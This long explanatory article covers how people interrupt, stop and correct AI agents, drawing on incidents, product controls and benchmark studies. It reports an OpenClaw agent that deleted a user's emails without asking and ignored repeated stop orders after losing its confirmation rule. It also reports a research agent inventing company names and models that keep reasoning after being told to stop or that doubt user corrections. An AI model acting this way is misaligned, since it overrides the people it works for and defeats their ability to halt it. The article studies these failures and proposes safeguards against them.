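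People often can't tell whether the agent has read a message. OpenClaw's help pages include the question "Why does it feel like the bot 'ignores' rapid-fire messages?" In *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, a user describes sending "go" five times while Codex was working and concluding that "Steer" behaved more like a queue. The agent may have been thinking and writing without calling any tools, which would have left no gap for delivering the message. The user found the queueing handy for lining up work in stages, but it would alarm someone trying to prevent a mistake.

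Claude Code shows sent messages in grey until the model starts responding to them, and GitHub recommends showing how many messages are waiting. The interface should also show what each message is waiting for, such as the end of a test or of the whole task. Replit's agent works through its queue only while the person has the project editor open on a computer or phone, so a queued correction may not be processed if they close it. A "read" label should mean the software has included the message in a request to the model. It can't show that the model understood the correction or will follow it.

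An instruction can also disappear after it reaches the model, when the software replaces a long conversation with a summary. Anthropic recommends keeping lasting rules in a separate instruction file and lets people specify what a summary should preserve. The interface should display the instructions that are still in force and flag any that the summary left out. For a rule such as "ask before deleting anything", a permission setting is safer, because the software can block the deletion even if the summary omitted the rule.

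### The OpenClaw inbox

A widely reported incident in February 2026 shows what can happen without such a setting. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had connected OpenClaw to an email inbox and told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting emails without asking. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and described having "to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb". The agent was running on that computer.

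The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake" to move to the full inbox, which was too large for the instructions that had worked in the test. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent lost the instruction to seek approval when the software condensed its context. It also records that Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop.

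Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces a screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. One of its commands included the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for emails on a list of ones to keep.

Yue described the incident publicly and shared the messages, but the press reports all depend on Yue's account. Reports differ about the damage: Ahmed quotes Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, as saying that the agent deleted the entire inbox, whereas the AI Incident Database records only an attempt to delete emails. It is unclear why the orders to stop had no effect. They may have been queued behind a running command, or the model may have received them and continued.

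OpenClaw (2026) expanded the list of phrases that act as a stop command in version 2026.2.24. The version number suggests that it was released the day after Yue's post, though it may already have been in preparation. The additions include "please stop", "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", as well as stop words in several other languages. The software also accepts punctuation at the end, so "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" works.

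However, the phrase has to be the whole message, so "Please stop deleting my emails" would presumably go to the model as ordinary text. Looser matching would mistake ordinary instructions, such as "stop at the first restaurant with a free table", for commands to stop the task. A stop button avoids having to interpret words.

### Stopping the software instead of asking the model

A typed "stop" that the model has to read can fail in the same ways as any other message. It may wait behind a long tool call, the model may misunderstand it, or a later summary may leave it out. A person is also most likely to need it when the agent is misreading or has forgotten its instructions, which is when the model's judgement is least dependable.

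A stop control should therefore act on the software that runs the agent. The software can cancel the request to the model, end the running tool and prevent another from starting, whatever the model would have done next. Codex has a separate interrupt request that does this for the task in progress, and AgentScope cancels the running operation when it receives an interruption signal. *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes another coding agent, in which the user can send a stop signal to the tool that runs shell commands and cancel a command partway through.

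The same reasoning applies to taking away an agent's permissions. A steering message in OpenClaw doesn't change which tools the agent may use during the task, and one in Codex can't change the restrictions on the agent's access to files and the network. If an organiser types "don't use my email account again", the model may comply, but the software will still let it send an email. A control that disconnects the account would work regardless of what the model does.

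The stop control also has to work from any device people use to start or supervise the agent. Yue could talk to the agent from a phone but had to reach another computer to stop it. The stop command should go through a connection that doesn't wait for the agent to finish what it is doing. The button should show "stopping" until the machine running the agent confirms that the agent has stopped. If the phone has lost its connection, the person needs to know immediately so that they can try another way to stop the agent.

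People will stop an agent sooner if stopping doesn't throw away good work. Claude Code keeps the work done so far when someone interrupts it, so an unnecessary stop loses little more than the step in progress. That makes it reasonable to stop first and work out what is wrong afterwards, especially when the next action might be hard to undo, such as sending an email.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

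Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output.

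The safe-state requirement matters for agents because interrupting a tool call at an arbitrary moment could leave a payment or database change half finished. The Article doesn't specify how quickly the system must halt or whether the stop may depend on the model. A chat message seems a poor way to meet the requirement because the model could misread it, but the text doesn't explicitly rule out using one.

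High-risk systems include many used in recruitment, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants would normally fall under Article 14, but one that books a dinner or tidies a personal inbox would not. The original Act applies these rules from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses on its list, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so the actual deadlines depend on the outcome of that proposal.

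## Passing notes to an AI system during a research task

An agent that only searches and reads can do less harm than one that books tables and sends emails. Its mistakes are mostly poor choices about what to look for and what to believe, and a person can often correct them by steering it with a short note. Several companies offer agents of this kind, under the name "deep research", that search the web, read the pages they find and write a report with citations.

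Research questions often change as findings come in. *Interaction As Intelligence Part 1* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a participant who began by asking about trends in interfaces that help people interpret machine-learning models. By the end, the participant wanted to know which fields the researchers behind that work had moved into, which would have been hard to include in the original request.

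Runs are also long, and may take 5 to 30 minutes according to OpenAI's *search and deep research*. If the agent takes a wrong turn in the second minute and nobody can correct it, most of the run may be useless, and a follow-up request means another long wait.

The finished report doesn't show the choices that shaped it. Russo, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Carnot*, imagine an analyst who asks for the main complaints about a company's products and gets a polished paragraph reporting only minor ones. The agent had looked for complaints in the ratings and ignored the written reviews, but the paragraph doesn't show this. Someone who saw the agent filtering the reviews could have corrected it with one sentence.

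### What a note should change

In an example from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a person researching bookshelves remembers partway through that the wall is 72 inches wide and that they can't drill into it. This is a missing constraint. The other notes in the table are invented but concern the same bookshelf.

| Note | Later searches | Sources already found | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing constraint: "72 inches wide, no drilling" | Include the limits | Keep them, but recheck each shelf | Drop the shelves that don't fit |
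| Source to use: "Read the consumer association's tests" | Open it early and follow its references | Compare them with it | Cite it and point out disagreements |
| Source to avoid: "Ignore the shops' own reviews" | Skip those pages | Remove them | Drop claims that have no other support |
| Wrong assumption: "It's for vinyl records, not paperbacks" | Look for shelves that hold more weight | Keep the measurements, discard verdicts such as "strong enough" | Redo every conclusion that relied on the assumption |
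| More depth: "How do freestanding shelves stay upright?" | Several searches on one topic | Keep them all | Expand that part |
| More breadth: "Consider cabinets too" | Move on to new topics | Keep them all | Add alternatives and shorten the rest |

Notes about depth and breadth are the easiest to act on because everything the agent has found is still valid. Notes that correct a wrong assumption are the hardest because the agent has to work out which findings depended on it, and by Gulati and colleagues' reasoning, more findings will depend on it the longer the person waits. A note to avoid a source is also harder to follow than it looks, because the page usually stays in the model's context unless the software removes it.

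### ChatGPT's controls

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI began letting people send new information to deep research or GPT-5 Pro (a slower model for difficult questions) while it was working, by clicking "Update" in the sidebar and sending a message. Before that, according to TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback*, they had to stop the model, rewrite the request and start again. TechRadar gives the example of an analyst who discovers halfway through that a key source is out of date and asks for 2024 data instead of 2022 data.

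OpenAI promised that people could pass notes to the agent during a research task without losing progress. That is ideal when a note adds a detail, such as the width of a wall. When a note corrects a wrong assumption, though, the agent should discard some of its progress, and OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement how the model selects what to keep.

On 10 February 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT Deep Research a research plan that people can edit before the run starts, a progress view and the option to change direction partway through. Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-5.2 and real-time controls* reports that users had often complained about being unable to change a request during a run. The Update button had already been available for three months, so perhaps many of these users hadn't noticed it.

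The February version also lets people list websites for the agent to search. By default, the agent searches only those sites, but a checkbox lets it search elsewhere while giving them priority, according to TechFinitive's *ChatGPT Deep Research just got a lot more useful for businesses*.

OpenAI has since let people redirect tasks outside deep research while they run. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking began showing a plan at the start of some answers so that people could redirect it as it worked. People can also redirect ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks that OpenAI launched in July. In deep research, they can now edit the plan beforehand, watch progress, interrupt to adjust the focus and change which sources the agent may use, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. In *Deep research*, OpenAI advises people to watch the plan as it runs and interrupt to clarify, narrow the scope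 or add sources. Interrupting should work well when a person has just remembered a constraint, but it won't help with a wrong assumption unless the display shows that the agent has made one.

### Finding the thing to correct

In *InterDeepResearch*, Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked eight frequent users of deep research systems to run a task they would like to take part in. Where the system showed its progress, users said aloud when they would step in and what they would do. Afterwards, they talked about what had made this difficult.

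All eight people wanted to be able to redirect the agent. One person could see that it was searching or reading, but not what it was searching for. Another had noticed agents drifting off course and could "only watch helplessly". People also found it tedious to trace a conclusion in the report back to its evidence. Asking for changes after the report was finished started another long run, and it was hard to get back to the point where they had wanted to intervene.

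The team's own system, InterDeepResearch, keeps a record with three levels. The lowest contains information: the user's messages, search results, web pages and the agent's own write-ups. The middle level contains the actions that produced each piece of information, along with the earlier actions they depended on. If *Aₜ* is the list of actions so far and *Iₜ* is the information so far, the next action is

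*aₜ₊₁* = *f*(*Aₜ*, *Iₜ*),

where *f* can be either the agent or the user. A person's message is therefore a step in the research, just like a search. The top level groups actions into sessions, which begin and end at milestones such as a message from the user or a summary of progress.

The screen shows a chat-style list of actions, a graph of how the actions depend on each other, and cards with the full text of what the agent found. People can press Stop at any time and type a message, which can quote a passage from a card. They can also select a passage and press "Trace", which sends another AI agent back through the graph to look for the evidence behind that passage.

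The record helps keep corrections from getting lost. To save space in the model's context, the software replaces web pages and search results with pointers once the agent has written them up. When a new session starts, it replaces everything except the milestones with pointers. A user's message counts as a milestone, so it stays in full. Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw apparently wasn't protected in this way.

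Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a recruiter using an agent to find Chinese founders in the Winter 2026 intake of Y Combinator, a startup investor. The recruiter traces one name, sees that the agent is gathering information from scattered pages, and tells it to find a complete list of companies first. Later, the agent reports that many company pages don't exist. The recruiter checks the list, finds that the agent has made up the company names, quotes the list and tells the agent to follow it in order.

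Both problems would have been very hard to spot in a finished report. But the example is a demonstration of the features, and the recruiter in it is unusually attentive.

### Whether notes improve the result

InterDeepResearch did better than the deep research products from Perplexity and Google on two benchmarks of difficult search questions, Xbench-DeepSearch-v1 and Seal-0. Nobody intervened in these runs, so the results show that the agent can research well on its own but don't show whether notes improve its work.

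Pan and colleagues also had 15 frequent users try the system, first on a task from a set list and then on a question of their own. On a scale from 1 to 5, the users gave it an average of 4.8 for making the research process clear, 4.4 for flexible steering and 4.5 for satisfaction with the result. The study didn't compare the system with another one, and the ratings don't show whether the reports were accurate. One user was confident that the report was truthful because they had come to trust the agent while working with it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants also became more confident when they had a better display, but they didn't catch more errors.

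Two users asked for stronger controls than messages. One wanted to delete earlier material from the context, and the other wanted to edit it. These controls would help with wrong assumptions and unwanted sources.

Ye and colleagues did make comparisons. In their system, Deep Cognition, people can pause the agent, change its search terms, tell it which pages matter and edit the draft report. The agent also asks multiple-choice questions when a request is vague. Thirteen graduate students each had 30 minutes to work with it on a question of their own, and put the same question to three commercial systems. They rated the reports from 1 to 5:

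| | Deep Cognition | Deep Cognition without interaction | Gemini | OpenAI | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 4.4 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Up-to-date content | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Coverage | 4.0 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Depth | 3.9 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Relevance | 3.8 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Helpfulness | 4.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Average | 4.1 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 |

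Interaction raised Deep Cognition's average score by 63 per cent. But Gemini's reports scored slightly higher overall, even though the students hadn't guided Gemini during its runs. The biggest gap was in relevance, where notes from the person who asked the question should help most. The students' effort may mostly have made up for a weaker agent. They found Deep Cognition much easier to collaborate with (4.6, compared with 3.2 for Gemini) and its results more worth the effort (4.5, compared with 4.1). However, they knew which report they had worked on, which may have affected their ratings.

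In a second test, Ye and colleagues used 22 questions with right and wrong answers from BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese-language benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. Four graduate-level users and four people with roughly middle-school knowledge worked with Deep Cognition.

| | Correct answers out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Deep Cognition with graduate-level users | 16 |
| Deep Cognition with less knowledgeable users | 10 |
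| Deep Cognition with no intervention | 9 |
| Gemini | 9 |
| OpenAI | 9 |
| Grok 3 | 5 |

This is better evidence that notes can help, and it suggests that their value depends heavily on who writes them. The less knowledgeable users added one correct answer and the graduates added seven. Both groups were tiny, though, and no one tested how many questions the graduates could have answered with an ordinary search engine, so some of the improvement may have come from their own searching. The commercial systems date from 2025, and people may be less able to improve on the results of their successors.

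### Which choices people want to make

Few people will want to comment on every step. Participants in Ye and colleagues' study got involved when the agent was clarifying the request, when they had knowledge or sources to add, when a page deserved a closer look, and when a search was open-ended. They mostly left the agent alone while it reasoned or summarised pages. A display that highlights choices of direction and sources would suit this pattern.

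Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) collected much more data on what people want an agent to do in *DRACULA*. Over five weeks, 19 computer science researchers picked questions that real users had asked a research system. For each question, a language model proposed up to eight actions, such as adding a section on datasets. The researchers selected the ones they wanted, and the system wrote a report based on their selections. The researchers made 8,103 choices and then judged how well the system had carried out 5,230 actions.

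| Type of action | Share chosen |
|---|---|
| Summarise the key points | 80% |
| Compare options side by side | 77% |
| Add tools and resources | 59% |
| Make connections to other fields | 49% |

These are the two most popular and two least popular types. Researchers most often turned an action down because it would narrow the scope too much (397 cases). Other reasons were that the topic was irrelevant (326), the action missed their goal (294), or it went beyond what they needed (261). They cited the system's limitations only 19 times, so the system was better at carrying out actions than at guessing which ones they wanted.

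Balepur and colleagues then tested whether a model could predict the choices. A perfect prediction would score 1, and random guessing scored about 0.50. GPT-5 scored 0.61 when it saw examples from all the researchers and 0.68 when it saw past choices by the person whose choices it was predicting.

There may be a limit to how much such predictions can improve. Five months later, 18 of the researchers chose again for four of their old questions. Their new choices predicted their old ones with a score of only 0.67, about the same as GPT-5's score on those questions. Some people had changed their goals. One had wanted a new interpretation of why models make things up, but was now looking for solutions. Another had wanted a definition of fall detection for an audience, and no longer needed it when reading the report alone.

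In a follow-up, researchers chose 86 per cent of the actions a model suggested based on their past choices, 82 per cent of those based on the question alone, and 74 per cent of those based on preferences they had described in writing. So an agent can make good suggestions by learning from a person's past choices, but it still needs to let them say when they want something different. The researchers made all these choices before the system wrote the report, and they might want different things after seeing some findings.

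### Rerunning a single operation

When a person sends a note, the model has to work out which parts of the research it affects. Carnot, a system built by Russo and colleagues, lets people change the affected part directly. It turns a request into a series of operations, such as loading the reviews, filtering out the complaints and grouping them by topic. It displays these in a notebook, a document made up of cells that people can run one at a time, with one operation in each cell. For each operation, people can read a summary of what it does, the code or instructions behind it, or its input and output data.

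Suppose the analyst runs the first few cells and finds that the filter uses only the ratings. They can edit the filter's instructions to include the written reviews, then run it again. Carnot reuses the results of earlier operations that the change doesn't affect, so it doesn't have to load and prepare the reviews again. The analyst could also type the correction into a chat window. Carnot then revises the relevant operations and shows the new plan before running it.

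This is a good way to handle a wrong assumption, because the software tracks what depends on what. It also lets people test a fix on one operation before paying to run the rest. But they have to find the faulty operation first, and a filter that wrongly labels a few complaints as neutral will be easy to miss among 1,000 reviews. Carnot also doesn't guarantee that its plans are correct.

For now, Carnot works on files that people upload and can't search the web. Russo and colleagues present it as a demonstration, without a user study. Open-ended research may be harder to divide up this way, since each page can change what the agent should look for next. A notebook seems best suited to questions where the material has already been collected and the same operation applies to all of it.

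### Notes that favour what the user already believes

Someone who keeps telling an agent which sources to trust may end up with a well-referenced report that agrees with them. Balepur and colleagues warn that systems designed around the actions people choose could reinforce confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour support for one's existing beliefs. Deep Cognition could make this worse because it learns which websites and search terms a person prefers and uses them to guide later searches, so a few early choices can influence the rest of the session.

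The evidence from these studies is indirect and mixed. The researchers in Balepur and colleagues' study objected most often to narrowing the scope, which is somewhat reassuring, but their least popular type of action was making connections to other fields, one way people find ideas they weren't looking for. Interaction raised Deep Cognition's coverage ratings from 2.4 to 4.0, so the students' notes don't seem to have narrowed the reports overall. However, the students rated the reports themselves, and people who steer an agent away from an opposing view are unlikely to mark the report down for leaving it out.

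The BrowseComp-ZH results show that notes can lead an agent towards the correct answer, but few people have strong feelings about obscure factual questions. A more direct test of whether notes cause bias would give a disputed question to people with opposing views, let half of them send notes, and compare the sources and conclusions in their reports. If notes cause bias, the reports from opposing sides should differ more among people who sent notes than among those who didn't.

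In the meantime, it would help if agents treated notes about what the person wants differently from notes about what is true. The owner of the wall is the authority on whether anyone can drill into it, so the agent should accept the owner's decision. If the same person writes that a study is unreliable, the agent should look for evidence on both sides before dropping the study. The recruiter supported the correction about the invented companies with a list, which the agent could check.

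Restricting the search to a few chosen websites is riskier on a disputed question than giving them priority, because the agent never sees what the other sites contain. The agent could also list in its report the notes it followed and what it left out because of them, such as "left out six studies at the user's request", since the reader is often not the person who sent the notes.

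## What models do with a correction that arrives late

Even if a correction reaches the model in time, the model may not act on it properly. Suppose the organiser's message, "the 19th, not the 12th", arrives while the agent is comparing restaurants. The agent might reply "Got it, the 19th" and then book the table it had already found for the 12th. It might switch to the 19th but forget that two guests are vegetarian. Or it might report who is free on the 19th and never book anything.

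*EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found all three failures in voice assistants. Synthetic voices interrupted four assistants mid-answer with new information, such as a smaller budget. Of 800 responses, 527 failed. In 35 per cent of the failures the assistant didn't apply the new information correctly, in 38 per cent it forgot an earlier requirement, and in 25 per cent it abandoned the original task. The best assistant passed 48.5 per cent of its conversations and the worst 16.5 per cent. These pass rates are probably lower than they would be in everyday use, because the test included only conversations that at least one assistant had already failed.

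The team also took 48 conversations and gave the same information after the assistant had finished speaking. Failures fell from 92 to 55, so the interruption itself seems to have caused many of the original failures.

### InterruptBench

In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), Zou, Miao and colleagues ran a similar test on agents that use websites. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on working copies of a forum, a code-hosting site, a map, a shop and a shop's management system. A program checks whether the agent gave the right answer or left the site in the right state.

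For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote the request so that something was wrong with it, and wrote a message to put it right. The researchers reviewed the results by hand. The examples here are invented:

| Kind of change | Problem with the first request | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Leaves out a detail | "It needs step-free access" |
| Revision | Contains a wrong detail | "The 19th, not the 12th" |
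| Retraction | Contains an unwanted condition | "It doesn't have to be Italian" |

The agent first worked on the flawed request until it finished. The researchers then replayed the first 60 per cent of its actions, inserted the message and let the agent continue. If the original run took ten actions, the message arrived after the sixth.

They measured success with a curve. Let *N* be the number of tasks and *τ* the number of actions the agent takes after the message before it succeeds. Then

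*SR(k)* = (number of tasks with *τ* ≤ *k*) / *N*.

*SR(10)* is the share of tasks the agent completes within ten actions of the message. For additions, Opus 4.5 reached about 50 per cent after ten actions and 55 per cent after 30. The other models also improved little after about ten actions. If an agent hasn't recovered by then, giving it more time probably won't help much.

The final success rates below are calculated from Zou and colleagues' published counts. The figures in brackets are for runs in which the message never arrived.

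| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

The messages clearly helped, but even the best model failed almost half of the tasks. It is hard to tell how many of these failures came from the interruption, because the researchers didn't run the agents with the full, correct request from the start, and some tasks would have been too hard even then. Although the messages were meant to be essential, some evidently weren't, since Opus 4.5 completed 30 per cent of the retraction tasks without one.

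Additions changed the number of actions by one or less on average, but they had a larger effect on how much the models wrote. Haiku's average output rose from 3,896 to 5,595 tokens (words or pieces of words) per task, while Opus's rose only from 1,635 to 1,773. Haiku spent most of the extra tokens on tasks that it failed with or without the message. Retractions often shortened the work. Opus took an average of 12 actions with the message and 20 without it, perhaps because it could stop trying to meet a condition that no longer applied.

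In one to five of the 165 addition tasks, depending on the model, the agent failed with the message but succeeded without it. Some of these cases may be due to random variation between runs.

In another test, the researchers split the changes across three messages. Success rose as the messages arrived, from 5 to 42 per cent for Opus, as expected, since the agent didn't have the whole request until the third. Opus's final score was lower with three messages than with one (42 per cent, compared with 52 to 55), as was DeepSeek's (21 per cent, compared with 26 to 30), while Sonnet and Haiku did about as well as before. The requests in the three-message test had more wrong with them to begin with, so the number of messages may not have caused the lower scores.

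An agent can accept a correction without applying it. In one example, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user added that the trip would start from Randyland, an art museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" box and reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changed the box and calculated the routes again.

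Zou and colleagues say their interruptions supply necessary information without invalidating earlier progress. Changing the date of the dinner is a harder case because it can invalidate work the model has already done.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone interrupts that reasoning. They recorded models' full reasoning on maths and programming problems, cut it off after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent, inserted a message and let the model continue from there.

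Some messages told the model to stop and answer, some asked it to hurry, and others corrected the problem. Each type of message had its own typical failure:

| Failure | Message | What the model does | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning leakage | Stop and answer | Continues reasoning inside the answer | Answers up to 10 times as long |
| Panic | Hurry up | Abandons its reasoning and gives a wrong answer | Over 90% of new errors |
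| Self-doubt | A correction | Questions the correction and continues with the original problem | About 80% of errors |

These figures are for interruptions 30 per cent of the way through. Leakage has no share of errors because it mainly makes answers longer. In one case, a model was told to stop but kept working out the solution in comments that filled its program. The paper also gives a lower figure for panic, up to 80 per cent of the lost performance, but by either measure panic was the main problem with asking models to hurry.

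To create the corrections, the researchers changed details of a problem and then had the message change them back. One problem was about groups of students taking turns in an escape room. The model first read that six could enter at a time, and the message corrected this to eight. To check that the models weren't remembering the original answers, the researchers also gave them the altered problems without the correction. The models almost never gave the original answers.

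In the worst case across the models and problem sets, accuracy fell by 60 per cent when a correction came late. In one example of self-doubt, a model read a correction that changed the starting score from 0 to 1, then objected that the problem gave it as 0. The models' instructions had included a warning to expect such corrections.

Some suspicion of corrections is useful in an agent that reads web pages, since a page could contain a fake one. The software should therefore mark the user's messages in a way that a web page can't imitate.

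Wu and colleagues found that a short addition to the message, written in the model's own voice, could reduce the model's self-doubt. It included the line "I have verified that the update is provided by the user." The addition restored accuracy on the two easier sets of maths problems and helped with the harder maths and the programming, though Qwen3 still had trouble with the latter. A reworded version worked about as well. With the addition, models usually needed less reasoning to take in a correction than to start again. This fix is for developers, since users of most products can't write into a model's reasoning.

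The main results come from three fairly small models that anyone can download: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2. The team found the same problems in several others, including the larger GPT-OSS-120B. It panicked 53 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the 20B version. The team couldn't run the full test on commercial models because their developers don't let outsiders edit the reasoning. Instead, they turned off GPT-5.4 Mini's built-in reasoning and had it reason in its visible answer. All three failures appeared, but the model is much weaker than normal in this setup.

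The 60 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the strongest current models fail. Many agents also avoid this exact situation because their software delivers messages between calls to the model instead of interrupting its reasoning.

### Does it matter how late the message is?

Zou and colleagues also varied when the message arrived:

| Point in the original run | Opus 4.5 success | Sonnet 4.5 success |
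|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47% | 47% |
| 40% | 56% | 44% |
| 60% | 55% | 41% |
| 80% | 57% | 42% |

The paper concludes that large models can make good use of late messages, while smaller ones do worse the later a message comes. The evidence for the decline in smaller models is shaky. The paper prints identical results for Haiku and DeepSeek at three of the four points, and for Qwen and Mistral at one, so somebody probably copied some rows by mistake.

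Even so, the results for Opus seem to contradict those of Gulati and colleagues, whose agents gained nothing from learning the goal of a short task 70 per cent of the way through. The results probably differ because of how much work the message made useless. In InterruptBench, the agent could keep what it had done, and it seems to have had up to 30 more actions to finish. In the reasoning experiment, a late correction could undermine most of what the model had written.

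### Tests on newer models

Several tests from the second half of 2026 use more recent models. The user changes the request between the model's replies, so these tests measure whether a model can follow a revised request but not whether it can handle an interruption.

In Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, conversations ended with the same request that the model received all at once in the comparison. GPT-5.5 solved these shares of the tasks:

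| | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request at once | 99% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Two details revised | 97% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Two changes of task | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| Two revisions, two changes of task and two added details | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

A revised detail, such as a new date, made little difference. Changing the task did more harm, at least in maths and database queries. The four-point rise in code repair success after revisions means little, because there were only 50 repairs. Models seem to be getting better at handling late corrections. In the most complicated conversations, success on code repair fell from 72 per cent to zero for GPT-5.1, which often ran out of tool calls. It fell from 80 to 62 per cent for GPT-5.2 and from 86 to 80 per cent for GPT-5.5.

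Models did much worse in longer conversations with more changes. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had simulated users replace some details of their requests and withdraw others. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59 per cent of tasks when it got the final request directly, 34 per cent after a few changes and 18 per cent in the hardest conversations. GPT-5.4 solved 61, 38 and 22 per cent. Conversations of the same length without changes lowered the scores far less, so length alone can't explain the drop.

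Mentioning an idea to a model and then rejecting it can make the model's work worse. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 414 tasks, revealing each task one piece at a time. On average, the models solved 55 per cent when nothing changed, 50 per cent when the user proposed a change and accepted it, and 47 per cent when the user proposed the same change and rejected it. After a rejection, the rejected idea appeared in 60 per cent of the new errors. For example, an organiser who types "Maybe the 26th? No, keep the 19th" could end up with a table booked for the 26th.

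The two newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic in that study did somewhat better. Combining their results across the four types of task gives:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task in one message | 95% | 93% |
| In pieces, no change | 61% | 63% |
| In pieces, change accepted | 62% | 60% |
| In pieces, change rejected | 58% | 54% |

Both models' performance dropped much more when they received the task in pieces than when the task changed. Sonnet 5 did as well with accepted changes as with no change. None of these studies includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may well handle a single clear correction. There is less reason to assume that they can sort through a long conversation full of abandoned ideas.

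Real projects can also last much longer than these tests. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) analyses 178 messages in which a researcher steered an AI system over 35 days. The system kept to fixed rules, but the researcher had to repeat requests that called for judgement. For example, the researcher sent eight messages over almost three weeks asking it to read the literature while experiments ran, and the habit still didn't last. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that people should turn a repeated request into a definite rule where they can, such as "read two papers during every run".

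### Training models to accept changes

Wu and colleagues suggest training models on simulated interruptions, with penalties for leakage, panic and self-doubt, but leave this to future work. Other researchers have trained models to handle a related problem, changes between replies.

Chen and colleagues train a model to answer a conversation as if it had been given only the current request. They use two copies of the model. One is given a single message with the complete, up-to-date request. The other is given the whole conversation, including old and rejected details, and writes an answer. Training adjusts the second copy so that its predictions for each next word in that answer move closer to the first copy's. Across four small models, average accuracy rose from 40 to 51 per cent.

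Zhang and colleagues trained a medium-sized model on examples in which another model explicitly kept track of the current request. Its average score in changing conversations rose from 0.30 to 0.46 out of 1. Its score on requests given all at once fell slightly, from 0.75 to 0.72. Both methods helped, but neither brought models close to their performance when given the whole request in one message.

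*Asynchronous Reasoning* (Yakushev, Babina et al., 2025) adapts existing models, without any training, to take in new input, reason and write an answer at the same time. This cut the wait for the start of an answer from minutes to five seconds or less. The method could get a correction to the model sooner, but the model would still have to incorporate it.

### What an interface should do with a correction

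An interface should encourage people to send a correction as soon as they are sure of it. The message box should stay open and visible while the agent works, and when the agent shows a plan or progress summary, it should ask for changes to the details that most of the work depends on. People who are still making up their minds should be able to edit or withdraw a message before the model reads it. In Chen and colleagues' longer conversations, proposing and rejecting four changes lowered accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 8 points for four rounds of clarification.

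The software should also give the model the whole revised request, not just the correction. When Tack and colleagues restated the full current request at every turn, GPT-5.5's success on database queries after the task changed rose from 65 to 75 per cent, close to the 80 per cent it achieved when given the whole request at once. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's average score rose from 0.37 to 0.55 when they gave it the correct final request, and to 0.47 when another model wrote the final request. Two ordinary ways to shorten the conversation made little difference (0.35 and 0.39), perhaps because a summary can keep both the old detail and the new one.

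Since an automatic restatement can be wrong, the person should see it too. After the organiser changes the date, the agent could show:

| Requirement | Now | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Thursday the 19th | Changed from the 12th |
| Guests | Nine | Unchanged |
| Food | Vegetarian options | Unchanged |
| Calendar checks | None for the 19th yet | To be redone |

This takes a few seconds to read and would reveal a forgotten requirement, but not that the agent had left the old date in a booking form, as happened with the map. So the interface should also show the date in the next tool call, taken from the call itself rather than from the agent's description of it. The software could also hold any call that still contains the 12th and ask the organiser about it.

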